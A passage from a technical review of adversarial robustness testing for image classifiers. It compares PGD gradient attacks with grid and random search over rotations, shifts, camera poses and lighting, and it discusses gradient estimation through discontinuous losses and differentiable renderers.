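where E means the average over w. The simplest jump is a step function, where L is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards. L(p + w) is then 1 exactly when w is at least −p, so F(p) is the probability of that event. As p increases, this probability follows a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Its slope is a bell curve:

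F′(p) = exp( −p² / (2σ²) ) / ( σ√(2π) ).

The slope is positive everywhere and steepest at the jump, so an attacker who climbs F moves towards the high side of the step, even when starting from the flat part below it.

Averaging the ordinary gradients does not work. The gradient of the step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the chance that p + w lands exactly there is zero. So however many samples the attacker takes, every sampled gradient is zero and so is their average. Suh and colleagues use this example to show that an average of correct gradients can be wrong.

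The missing slope comes from points that cross the jump. If p increases by a tiny amount h, a small share of the noisy points, roughly h times the density of the noise at the jump, moves from the low side to the high side. Each of them gains a full unit of loss, which raises the average. An ordinary gradient measures only how the loss changes while a point stays on its own side. For a loss that is smooth apart from a jump of height J at position c, the full slope is

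F′(p) = E[ L′(p + w) ] + J · φ(c − p),

where φ is the density of the noise. Averaging ordinary gradients gives the first term and leaves out the second. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes the same omission in simulations of robots that touch objects.

The attacker can recover both terms without differentiating L. Writing u for p + w turns the average into an integral,

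F(p) = ∫ L(u) φ(u − p) du.

Here p appears only inside the density, which is smooth. The derivative of φ(u − p) with respect to p is φ(u − p) · (u − p)/σ², and u − p is just w, so

F′(p) = E[ L(p + w) · w ] / σ².

In practice, the attacker draws many noise values, runs the model at each noisy point, multiplies each noise value by the loss it produced, and averages the results. Noise values that lead to a high loss pull the average in their direction. This is called a zeroth-order estimate because it uses only values of the loss. Suh and colleagues prove that it is unbiased, or correct on average, even when the loss has jumps. The estimate often varies widely between sets of draws, and they reduce this variation by subtracting L(p) from every loss. The subtraction doesn't change the estimate's average over many sets of draws because the noise w averages zero.

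In the example with the strip, the ordinary gradient at 0.50 is zero, but with σ = 0.1 the averaged loss there has a slope of about 3.6 towards the strip. At 0.20, the strip is four standard deviations away, so only about one noisy point in 32,000 lands on it. About one in 44 lands on the low hill, so the averaged slope points away from the strip.

Wider noise samples more distant points, but it also changes the objective. With σ = 0.3, the averaged loss over the low hill is about 0.29. If the strip were only 0.01 wide, the averaged loss at the strip would be about 0.13, although the true loss there is still 2.0. An attacker who maximised the average would then settle near −0.4, where the model is right. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) notes that such estimates are unbiased only for a smoothed version of the objective.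 Fischer and Ritschel start with wide noise and narrow it during the search. An attacker should also keep the noisy trial with the highest loss, since it may itself be a harmful input.

### How renderers handle edges

A renderer's gradient can omit the same term. Suppose an edge crosses a pixel, with white (1) to its left and black (0) to its right, and white covers a share e of the pixel. The pixel's average colour is then e, so its derivative with respect to e is 1. Many renderers estimate this average by sampling random points in the pixel. Each point is either white or black and stays that way when the edge moves by a tiny amount, so differentiating the samples gives zero.

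*Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) corrects this with edge sampling. The renderer picks extra points along triangle edges and uses the colour difference across each edge to estimate the missing term.

*Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026) tests optimization with and without the edge term in the gradient. In the test scene, a bar outside the frame casts a hard-edged stripe on a floor. The experiment shifts the bar 0.128 units sideways, then uses the software to move it back based only on the picture. With the edge term, three methods brought the bar to within 0.0001 units of the correct position in about 40 iterations. Without it, the gradient was zero and the bar did not move.

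The loss in that experiment did vary, but the gradient was zero because of how the software computed it. For the mug with the hidden handle, the zero gradient was correct. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by moving the parameter a small but finite distance and rendering again. If the loss changes, the zero gradient was misleading.

Another option is to smooth the sharp edges. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) describes a camera calibration that models a printed pattern as slightly blurred, so its colours no longer jump. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) softens the whole renderer. It replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a pixel lies inside a triangle with a probability, and it blends triangles at different depths instead of showing only the nearest. *Learning to Rasterize Differentiably* (2022) explains that this softening extends across the whole image, so gradients are non-zero throughout.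 The softening can therefore remove plateaus as well as jumps.

Softening makes the picture less accurate. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* that it makes solid objects transparent near their edges. A camera position that fools the model in the soft picture may be harmless in a sharp one, so the attacker has to check it in a sharp render.

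Laine and colleagues' own renderer keeps objects solid and smooths only their outlines. By design, it gives a zero gradient to any object that is off-screen or completely hidden, so plateaus remain. The usual way to find outlines is to check whether neighbouring pixels show different triangles. *DiffSoup* (2026) points out that this check misses the boundary of a transparent part of a triangle, because that boundary lies inside a single triangle.

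Some renderers draw a sharp picture and compute an approximate gradient separately. Laine and colleagues criticise one of these, Neural Mesh Renderer, because its gradients do not match the picture it draws. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used its gradients to search for positions and rotations of 30 three-dimensional objects, such as a school bus, that would make the Inception-v3 image classifier give a chosen wrong label. Each search started from the best pose in a random sample and ran for 100 iterations.

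The typical success rate was 32% with the renderer's gradients, 78% with random search and 92% with finite differences, which estimate each slope by rendering the scene at two slightly different settings. Alcorn and colleagues found the renderer's gradients "surprisingly noisy". They say the 32% is not directly comparable with the other rates, and each finite-difference step took 18 renderings while a random guess takes one, so the figures don't rank the methods fairly. Still, an evaluator who had tried only the renderer's gradients would have missed many poses that simpler searches found.

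### Steep ramps and substitute gradients

Many physics simulators replace each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the loss continuous. Averaged gradients are then correct in theory, but a finite sample can still mislead. Suppose a loss rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, with a slope of 1,000. With σ = 0.1 and p in the middle of the ramp, the averaged loss has a slope of about 4. But only one noisy point in 250 lands on the ramp, so about two thirds of batches of 100 points contain none. In those batches the attacker sees 100 gradients of zero, with no variation to suggest that anything is wrong. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

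Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, built a test for empirical bias. If the loss varies a lot between samples, the gradients should vary too. If they hardly vary, the method ignores them and uses the zeroth-order estimate. But on standard robot-control tasks, they obtained strong results without this test by giving less weight to whichever estimate was noisier, and concluded that empirical bias mattered little there. Those tasks optimise an average over noise. A search for the worst case is probably more exposed to this bias, because a harmful region can be too narrow to affect an average much.

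Softer ramps give more reliable gradients but less realistic physics. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses a ramp that is steep but still continuous, because averaging derivatives cannot in general recover the effect of a true jump. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) avoids the compromise by simulating hard contact and using a softer model only for the gradient. The softer model also gives a nonzero gradient before objects touch, when the correct contact gradient is zero.

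Shu and colleagues warn that such a substitute gradient need not be the gradient of the simulated loss, or of any function at all, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply directly. An attacker can still safely use it to find errors, because the attacker tests every candidate on the real simulation and model. But a failed search is weaker evidence of robustness than one that used correct gradients, because it may have stopped at a point that is not a local maximum of the true loss.

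## Rotating and shifting images: gradient search against a grid

A rotation and a shift together have only three parameters, so an evaluator can try evenly spaced combinations of all three and compare the result with PGD's. Engstrom and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 (published in 2019). On standard networks, a single PGD run did only about a third as much damage as a grid search. By comparison, in the pixel experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the breakable digits.

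### The experiment

The attacker turns a picture about its centre by an angle θ, then moves it δu pixels sideways and δv pixels up or down. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, ends up at

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Images can be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. Each shift can be up to 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet, which is roughly 10% of the image's width in each case. Black fills any space left empty.

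PGD took 200 steps from one random start, with a step size of 0.01 times the range of each parameter. The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 candidates. The angles were 2 degrees apart, and the shifts were 1.5 pixels apart on the small pictures and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. Worst-of-10 drew ten random combinations of angle and shifts and kept the one on which the network did worst.

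The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. "One random change" means a single random draw, with no search at all.

| Dataset | No attack | One random change | PGD | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

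PGD put the worst-case accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network at 62.69%, but the true figure is at most 2.80%. Engstrom and colleagues ran the same searches on 13 networks in all. On every network, ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did, and the grid lowered it further still.

PGD looks even weaker next to the single random change. Each run began at a random setting, so climbing the loss should have pushed accuracy well below what a random change alone produced. Accuracy was 14 points lower on MNIST, but only 0.3 points lower on ImageNet after 200 steps, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.8 points higher. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain this. Fixed steps can overshoot a peak in the loss, which hurts if the attack returns its last point instead of its best. A badly tuned attack could produce the same numbers, so the CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence about gradients in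 general than it first appears.

The attacker has to search the three parameters together. On the standard MNIST network, a grid over angles alone left 70.98% accuracy and a grid over shifts alone left 89.80%. Even if those two grids caused errors on entirely different digits, they would account for only 38 of the 73 percentage points of accuracy that the full grid removed. At least 35 points therefore come from digits that the network misclassified only when rotation and shift were combined.

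### Networks with other training

The gap between PGD and grid search depends heavily on how a network was trained. In the next table, "pixel-trained" networks were adversarially trained against small pixel changes, and "rotation-trained" networks were trained on images randomly rotated and shifted within the attacker's range.

| Network | No attack | One random change | PGD | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
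|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, rotation-trained | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation-trained | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, rotation-trained | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

The pixel-trained MNIST network has the largest gap, 80 points. It resembles the network in the Madry group's public challenge, which kept 88% accuracy through years of pixel attacks. A PGD evaluation would have made it look fairly robust to rotations and shifts, even though they could make it misclassify almost every digit.

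On the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD lowered accuracy 25 points further than a random change did, so the gradient helped a great deal here. Pixel training may also have made the loss less rugged in the rotation parameters, but this experiment didn't test that explanation. PGD's success on one network is a poor guide to its success on another, even with the same three parameters.

The rotation-trained ImageNet network was slightly more accurate after PGD (66.05%) than on untouched pictures (65.96%), while the grid cut its accuracy to 32.90%. PGD left accuracy above the untouched level because the network had trained on rotated and shifted pictures and did better on them, with 68.60% accuracy on single random changes. PGD started from such a change, lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and never tested the untouched picture. Adding that picture to the candidates would have brought the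 PGD figure down to 65.96% or lower. The grid includes an angle of zero with no shift, so accuracy under the grid can never exceed accuracy without an attack.

This network also shows how a weak attack can mislead someone choosing a defence. Training on random rotations raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 3 points when measured with PGD, but by 1.5 points when measured with the grid. The starting accuracy was also half as high when measured with the grid.

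### Evidence for the cause

Engstrom and colleagues attributed PGD's failure to the shape of the loss. Their loss plots showed many low peaks, mainly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions.

They also marked, for 50 pictures per dataset, which angles caused an error when the attacker could only rotate. The harmful angles often fell into several separate ranges. The network might misclassify a picture at −20 and +10 degrees but not in between. Any loss that is higher at errors than elsewhere must dip between two such ranges, so it has at least two peaks. Reaching any peak inside a harmful range is a success for the attacker, so having several makes the search easier. PGD fails when it gets stuck at low peaks where the network is still right, and those are visible only in the loss plots.

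The plots cover a few images and leave out the vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues did not report where the PGD runs stopped or how large the gradient was there, which would have shown whether each run ended on a low peak or a plateau. The explanation for MNIST is the weaker one, because flat regions should make the gradient useless, yet among the standard networks, PGD's advantage over a random change was largest on MNIST.

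The loss has no jumps here, because the experiment used bilinear interpolation to draw its images. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rate of change is bounded for rotation, shift and scaling with this kind of interpolation. The loss can still have corners. If three neighbouring pixels have values of 100, 200 and 150, the blended value rises by 100 over the first pixel of movement and falls by 50 over the next, so the slope changes sign at the middle pixel.

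Removing every jump from a renderer would therefore not protect an evaluator from this failure. Venkatesh and colleagues interpreted the result as evidence of a discontinuous loss landscape, which would suggest the wrong remedy.

### Why ten random guesses did so well

Random guessing works when a large share of the allowed changes is harmful. Worst-of-10 has an 89% chance of finding an error on a picture if 20% of the allowed changes are harmful, but a 10% chance if 1% are. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 39% of single random changes ended in an error, and worst-of-10 reduced accuracy 81% as much as the grid did. On MNIST, the figures were about 6% and 35%. The 39% and 6% are averages over all pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures had few harmful points on the grid, while a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of the points or more.

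Worst-of-10 is a useful minimum standard for an attack and needs no access to the network's gradients, but it is a poor estimate of the worst case. On MNIST, it left accuracy 47 points higher than the grid search did.

### How fair was the comparison?

The three searches used different amounts of computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. If the two passes take about equally long, PGD's 200 steps took as long as about 400 function evaluations, while the grid used 775 and worst-of-10 used 10. PGD therefore did worse than worst-of-10's random guesses despite using about 40 times as much computation.

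PGD had about half as much time as the grid, so a second run would have fit. One run produced an error rate of 20.16% on the standard MNIST network. Two runs could at most double that on average, even if they never broke the same digit, so accuracy would stay at about 60% or above, compared with 26.02% for the grid. The same calculation gives an accuracy of at least 25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.80% for the grid. On ImageNet it gives at least 26%, which is below the grid's 31.42%, so a tie is possible there.

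Engstrom and colleagues do not report PGD results with more restarts. Ten PGD runs begin at ten random settings, so if the attacker keeps the worst point visited, including the starting points, the result is on average at least as strong as worst-of-10. Ten runs would then have cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 20% or lower, compared with 62.69% for the single run. Much of the gap between PGD and worst-of-10 on that network may therefore come from comparing one start with ten. The experiment does not show how much further the gradient steps would have lowered accuracy in those ten runs. It shows that a single PGD run is an inadequate test of robustness to rotation, but not how PGD would do from hundreds of starts.

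PGD was also at a small disadvantage because it maximized the cross-entropy loss, which can be highest at a point the model still classifies correctly, while the grid search checked directly for a wrong label. The experiment didn't use adaptive step sizes either, since Croce and Hein published Auto-PGD only in 2020.

Another bias in PGD's favour is that the grid can miss harmful settings between its points, especially on ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts were 12 pixels apart. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst the grid found, so PGD's real shortfall is at least as large as the one in the tables.

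Shifting a picture can push part of the object out of the frame. To test whether this caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and used networks trained on pictures with such borders. The grid search still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so cropping was not the main cause.

*Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that worst-case accuracy under rotation can differ by more than 20% depending on the pixel interpolation method. A grid search result therefore applies to a network combined with one interpolation method, and an evaluator who changes the method should run the search again.

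### The 2019 confirmation

Because a grid search is too slow to repeat at every training step, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the result of worst-of-10. Training took roughly six times as long. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid attack was 52.76%, compared with 32.90% for training on single random changes. Accuracy on untouched pictures was 76.14%, about the same as with standard training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid attack rose from 58.90% to 69.17%.

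In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) compared this method with training on PGD, using the same limits and the same 775-point grid. They tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They confirmed that grid search finds the most failures. The table shows their average results for networks trained without an extra penalty in the loss.

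| Dataset | PGD-trained, no attack | PGD-trained, after PGD | PGD-trained, after grid | Worst-of-10-trained, no attack | Worst-of-10-trained, after grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% | 68.79% | 38.21% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 2 points, and the grid lowered it by 22. This confirmation has two weaknesses. First, the networks had been trained against PGD, which may have made PGD look weaker than it would on other networks. Second, the attack may have been very short. In training, Yang and colleagues ran PGD for five steps of 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels. If each step moves every parameter by the full step size, five steps can turn a picture by at most 1.5 degrees and shift it by at most 0.15 pixels. An attack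 with the same settings would do little more than try one random rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues' result does not have this second problem, because their attack ran for 200 steps of the same size and could cross the full 60 degrees.

PGD was a weak test but useful for training. On CIFAR-10, training on single random changes gave 58.29% accuracy under the grid attack, and training on PGD gave 69.74%. Yang and colleagues also added a penalty that grows when the network's raw outputs for the original and altered pictures differ. With one version of this penalty, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid attack was 75.89% for worst-of-10 training, 76.72% for worst-of-20 and 77.72% for PGD. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 49.30%, 49.98% and 52.58%. On SVHN the three methods were within 0.4 points of each other.

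A method can fail as a test but succeed in training because a test has to find the worst change for each picture, while training probably requires only a steady supply of pictures somewhat harder than random ones. Training also uses a new random start each time it returns to a picture. The gain from such short runs also suggests that the gradient is informative close to the starting point, even where following it for longer leads to a low local maximum of the loss.

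To check the grid, Yang and colleagues ran a finer one of 7,500 points, with 10 values for each of the two shifts and 75 angles, on nine combinations of dataset and training method. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.5 points lower than on the original grid. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with worst-of-10, it fell from 70.35% to 68.28%. These drops are small compared with the 20-point gap between PGD and the grid, but they are large enough to reverse a close ranking of two defences. Even the finer grid isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, since that would require a limit on how fast the loss can change between grid points.

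Other researchers have since used the 775-point grid as a standard attack. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) used it as its strongest test of spatial robustness, alongside a weaker grid of 135 points.

### A dissenting result

*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019), by contrast, found first-order search "fairly effective" for spatial attacks. It parametrised the spatial changes differently, which may have given its loss a different shape. An attack can also be effective enough to show that a network is fragile but still be far from the worst case. The attack in that study greatly reduced the accuracy of a network trained to resist pixel changes. PGD did the same to the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues, cutting its accuracy from 80.21% to 33.24%, but grid search cut it to 6.02%.

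### Recent models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of PGD with grid search on an image classifier or vision-language model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap on today's models is unknown.

Networks developed since 2017 are still sensitive to rotations and shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that moving the camera's view by a single pixel significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test pictures in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, with a gradient-free search over rotation, shift and scaling. Accuracy fell from 85.60% to 65.60% for one large transformer and from 75.60% to 23.40% for a smaller one. On a ResNet-50, with all the changes combined, accuracy was 46% under both their search and a grid, and 49% under random picks. They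 did not include PGD in this comparison.

Other recent work does not address this question. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measures vision-language models on common image corruptions, and *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) searches the parameters of image generators without gradients.

The most similar recent result comes from *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), which studied a system that helps a plane land by camera. A network called YOLOv8-Pose finds the four corners of the runway in the picture, and a geometric solver works out the plane's position from them. The attacker rolls the camera by up to 30 degrees and may also change the contrast, aiming for a position error of more than 1,000 metres. On 100 pictures, Auto-PGD often did worse than random sampling, much as plain PGD had on CIFAR-10.

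To obtain gradients, Theau and Ducoffe had to replace the usual solver with a differentiable one. They checked it on 1,000 pictures, where its median error was 6.8%, compared with 5.9% for the usual solver, and concluded that the shape of the loss caused Auto-PGD's failure. But the check compared the solvers' answers, not the quality of the gradients. The replacement was also erratic on badly placed corners, with a mean error of 58.6%, and a search for the largest position error moves toward such cases. Jumps in the estimated position may also have contributed. The system uses only the runway detection in which the network is most confident, so the estimate can change abruptly when a different detection becomes the most confident.

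## Traffic signs in 3D: grid search alone and grid search followed by PGD

Engstrom and colleagues' 775-point grid covers the three parameters of a rotation and a shift fairly closely. A camera and a light around a solid object can easily have seven parameters, and 775 points would allow fewer than three values for each. Venkatesh and colleagues built such a setting from 3D models of traffic signs. They compared grid search alone with grid search followed by PGD, which starts PGD from every grid point and keeps the worst result.

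### The scenes and the attacker's limits

Each scene contained one of 56 signs, a camera and a light. Venkatesh and colleagues rendered 200 images per sign with random camera positions and lighting, set aside one scene per sign for testing, and used 90% of the rest for training. The classifier, a small convolutional network, recognised 95% of the signs in unaltered scenes.

The attacker could move each parameter by up to 20% of its full range in either direction. The full ranges in the table come from *Supplementary material* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, 2023), and the other columns are calculated from them. The spacings also rely on the assumption that each grid includes both ends of the allowed interval.

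| Parameter | Full range | Attacker's limit | Spacing, four values | Spacing, three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera azimuth | −60° to 60° | ±24° | 16° | 24° |
| Camera elevation | −30° to 30° | ±12° | 8° | 12° |
| Camera tilt | −40° to 40° | ±16° | 10.7° | 16° |
| Camera distance | 0.2 to 0.3 m | ±0.02 m | 0.013 m | 0.02 m |
| Light azimuth | −25° to 25° | ±10° | 6.7° | 10° |
| Light elevation | −25° to 25° | ±10° | 6.7° | 10° |
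| Light intensity | 0.5 to 0.8 | ±0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

These limits keep the scenes fairly ordinary. Alcorn and colleagues let objects take any orientation, including upside down, and Inception-v3 typically recognised an object in only 3% of random poses. Venkatesh and colleagues instead wanted views that a car's camera might plausibly capture. For each of the seven parameters, their attacker searches an interval 40% as wide as the full range, so it covers 0.4⁷, or about 0.16%, of the space that the training scenes came from.

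PGD needs derivatives of the picture with respect to the camera and the light, so they rendered the signs with PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer. Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, explain that it can soften edges and depth much as *Soft Rasterizer* does, but mixes only a fixed number of the nearest triangles at each pixel. Each triangle's colour gets a weight proportional to

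e^(z/γ) / (1 + e^(d/σ)).

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's edge, negative when the pixel is inside, and z is larger for triangles closer to the camera. The setting σ controls how much the renderer blurs edges, and γ controls how much it blurs depth.

PyTorch3D also offers a version that uses only the nearest triangle. Venkatesh and colleagues do not say which version they used. They describe the loss as discontinuous but do not plot it, and the experiment doesn't show how many jumps the attacks encountered.

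### The budgets and the results

Venkatesh and colleagues measured computation in function evaluations. A PGD run with six steps uses seven evaluations, one at the starting point and one after each step. The plain grid had four values for each of the seven parameters, or 4⁷ = 16,384 points. Grid plus PGD had three values per parameter, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 starting points and 2,187 × 7 = 15,309 evaluations.

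The table shows accuracy under attack for the network with standard training. The numbers of backward passes are calculated from the settings.

| Attack | Starting points | PGD steps from each | Function evaluations | Backward passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 | 0 | 225 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random starts plus PGD | 45 | 4 | 225 | 180 | 0.51 |
| Grid | 16,384 | 0 | 16,384 | 0 | 0.35 |
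| Grid plus PGD | 2,187 | 6 | 15,309 | 13,122 | 0.27 |

An evaluator who stopped after 225 random guesses would have reported more than twice the accuracy that remained after grid search plus PGD. Other attacks also left accuracy higher than grid search plus PGD did. According to the supplement by Venkatesh and colleagues, accuracy was 0.56 after SPSA and 0.59 after the boundary attack, neither of which uses gradients. Two forms of evolutionary search left accuracy at 0.53 and 0.46 with about 225 evaluations.

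The small budget was meant for adversarial training, which repeats the attack for every training image. With about 10,000 training images, one pass through the data would need roughly 153 million renderings with grid plus PGD, compared with about 2.3 million for an attack that uses 225 evaluations per image.

### Why a coarser grid with climbing can beat a finer one

Going from three values to four for each of seven parameters multiplies the number of grid points by (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5, and narrows the gap between neighbouring camera azimuths from 24 degrees to 16. Taking six PGD steps from every point of the three-value grid instead multiplies the number of function evaluations by 7, almost the same factor.

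The step size was one sixth of the attacker's limit. If every step moves each parameter by the full step size, six steps can turn the camera by 24 degrees, the whole distance to the next grid value. So for about the same number of evaluations, the attacker can have fixed points 16 degrees apart, or points 24 degrees apart that can each climb as far as their neighbour. (The update formula that Venkatesh and colleagues print uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, in which case runs on gentle slopes would cover less ground.)

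A simple calculation shows when climbing is worth its cost. Suppose that the model errs in a region of width w along every parameter, and that six steps of PGD reach this region from anywhere in a surrounding box of width b. To be sure of finding the error, a plain grid needs a spacing of at most w, while grid plus PGD needs a spacing of at most b. With d parameters, the plain grid therefore needs about (b/w)ᵈ times as many points. Each PGD run takes seven forward passes and six backward ones. If the two kinds cost the same, grid plus PGD is cheaper when

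(b/w)ᵈ > 13.

With one parameter, the surrounding box has to be 13 times as wide as the harmful region before gradient steps are worth their computation. With three parameters it has to be about 2.4 times as wide, and with seven only 1.44 times. Gradient steps that would waste computation on a single angle can therefore be worthwhile in a 3D scene, provided the loss has a slope to follow. On a plateau they don't help, and the attacker has searched only a coarser grid.

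*Correspondence-Free Camera Pose Estimation by Matching Moments* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a different task, finding where a camera stood when it took a picture. It assumes that local refinement succeeds from any point within some distance r of the true position. A 3D grid with a spacing of 2r/√3 is then fine enough, because no point in a cube of that width is more than r from its centre. In seven dimensions the spacing would be 2r/√7, so a round basin needs a finer grid than a box-shaped one of the same width.

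The developers of that method had an advantage over an attacker because they could measure how often refinement succeeded on scenes with known camera positions. An attacker facing a new network doesn't know r. The method also saves time by subdividing only the most promising cells, but this can miss the true position, whose cell ranked in the top quarter in only 80% of grids. Venkatesh and colleagues avoided this risk by running PGD from every grid point.

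Grids can also produce many near-duplicate evaluations, a weakness that PGD may partly fix. Four of the seven parameters describe the camera, so the plain grid pairs each of 4⁴ = 256 camera positions with 4³ = 64 lighting settings. If the lighting hardly affects the network's output, most of those 16,384 evaluations are nearly the same. PGD moves the camera as well as the light, so runs that start from the same camera position can end at different ones.

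Some evidence suggests that lighting matters less. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) measured how nine scene parameters affected 20 image classifiers. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences on every model, and the lighting parameters had less effect. However, they varied camera distance eightfold, while the traffic-sign attacker could change it by at most 10%, so the ranking may not apply to the traffic signs.

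Galella and colleagues avoided the duplication by using Latin hypercube sampling instead of a grid, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and uses every slice once. Their 5,000 images of an object therefore had 5,000 different camera distances, whereas a grid with four values per parameter would have only four distances, however many points it contained.

### Costs that the evaluation count leaves out

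The two large attacks appear to use equal computation only because function evaluations exclude backward passes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts both forward and backward passes when comparing attacks. By that measure, grid search followed by PGD used 28,431 passes and grid search alone used 16,384.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a backward pass in training usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. But about half of the backward pass's arithmetic computes gradients for the network's weights, which an attacker does not need. If the software skips them, the two passes take about the same amount of arithmetic, and grid plus PGD took roughly 1.7 times as much computation as the plain grid. A fairer comparison would have used a grid of 25,600 points, with five values for two of the parameters and four for the rest, which might have found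 a few more errors than the plain grid did.

The plain grid could also have used a faster renderer, since it needs no derivatives. Alcorn and colleagues found their ordinary renderer several orders of magnitude faster than their differentiable one. PyTorch3D is newer and more efficient, so the difference may be much smaller now. But even if an ordinary renderer were only three times as fast, a grid with five values for every parameter (78,125 points) would finish sooner than grid plus PGD did, provided rendering takes most of the time.

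### Does the grid beat restarted PGD?

Accuracy was 0.27 when PGD started from a grid and 0.51 when it started from random points, but the grid supplied 2,187 starting points and the random version had only 45. Venkatesh and colleagues did not run PGD from 2,187 random starts on this network, so the experiment does not show that a grid beats random starts when both use the same number of points.

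The number of starts could explain the whole difference. If PGD reaches an error from 0.2% of the possible starting points for some sign, 45 random starts have about a 9% chance of finding the error, and 2,187 have about a 99% chance. The comparison between random search (0.60) and the plain grid (0.35) has the same problem, because the grid had 73 times as many points.

The experiment does test whether gradient steps are a good use of evaluations. The small budget gives the cleaner comparison because random search and random starts plus PGD drew their starting points in the same way. PGD had one fifth as many starting points but lowered accuracy to 0.51, compared with 0.60 for random search. PGD again used more computation, because of its 180 backward passes, but the result supports the claim by Venkatesh and colleagues that gradients are "locally meaningful" in parts of the parameter space.

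The comparison between the two grids is harder to interpret because neither grid contains the other. If both include the ends of each interval, they share only the 2⁷ = 128 points where every parameter is at an end of its interval. Only the three-value grid includes the unaltered scene. So neither attack is guaranteed to beat the other, and some of the advantage of grid plus PGD could come from where its starting points happen to lie.

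Comparing the same grid with and without PGD would settle this, but Venkatesh and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the three-value grid alone. Measuring it would have required no extra runs of the model, because every PGD run begins by evaluating its grid point.

Their published procedure may also understate how strong grid plus PGD is. It scores each run only after the last step, so a run that reaches a harmful scene and then steps past it can count as a failure. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack implementations return only the last point, whereas their benchmark always keeps the best one. If the procedure also kept the best point, grid plus PGD could never do worse than its starting grid.

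In the rotation experiments, ten random guesses beat 200 PGD steps, which seemed to show that gradients were almost useless to an attacker. The traffic sign results are consistent with this, because PGD only had to refine a grid search that already covered the parameter space coarsely. In the rotation experiments, a single PGD run had to search the whole space. Venkatesh and colleagues report no result for PGD from a single start.

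### A difference of four or five signs

If there were one test scene for each of the 56 signs, the test set would have only 56 images. The clean accuracy of 95% is consistent with this, since 53 of 56 is 94.6%. The difference between 0.35 and 0.27 would then be four or five signs.

The published figures do not quite match that number. Nineteen of 56 rounds to 0.34 and 20 of 56 rounds to 0.36, so no whole number of signs gives 0.35. The test set may have been a different size, or the figures may be averages over several networks. Venkatesh and colleagues give neither the size of the test set nor error bars in the main paper or the supplement.

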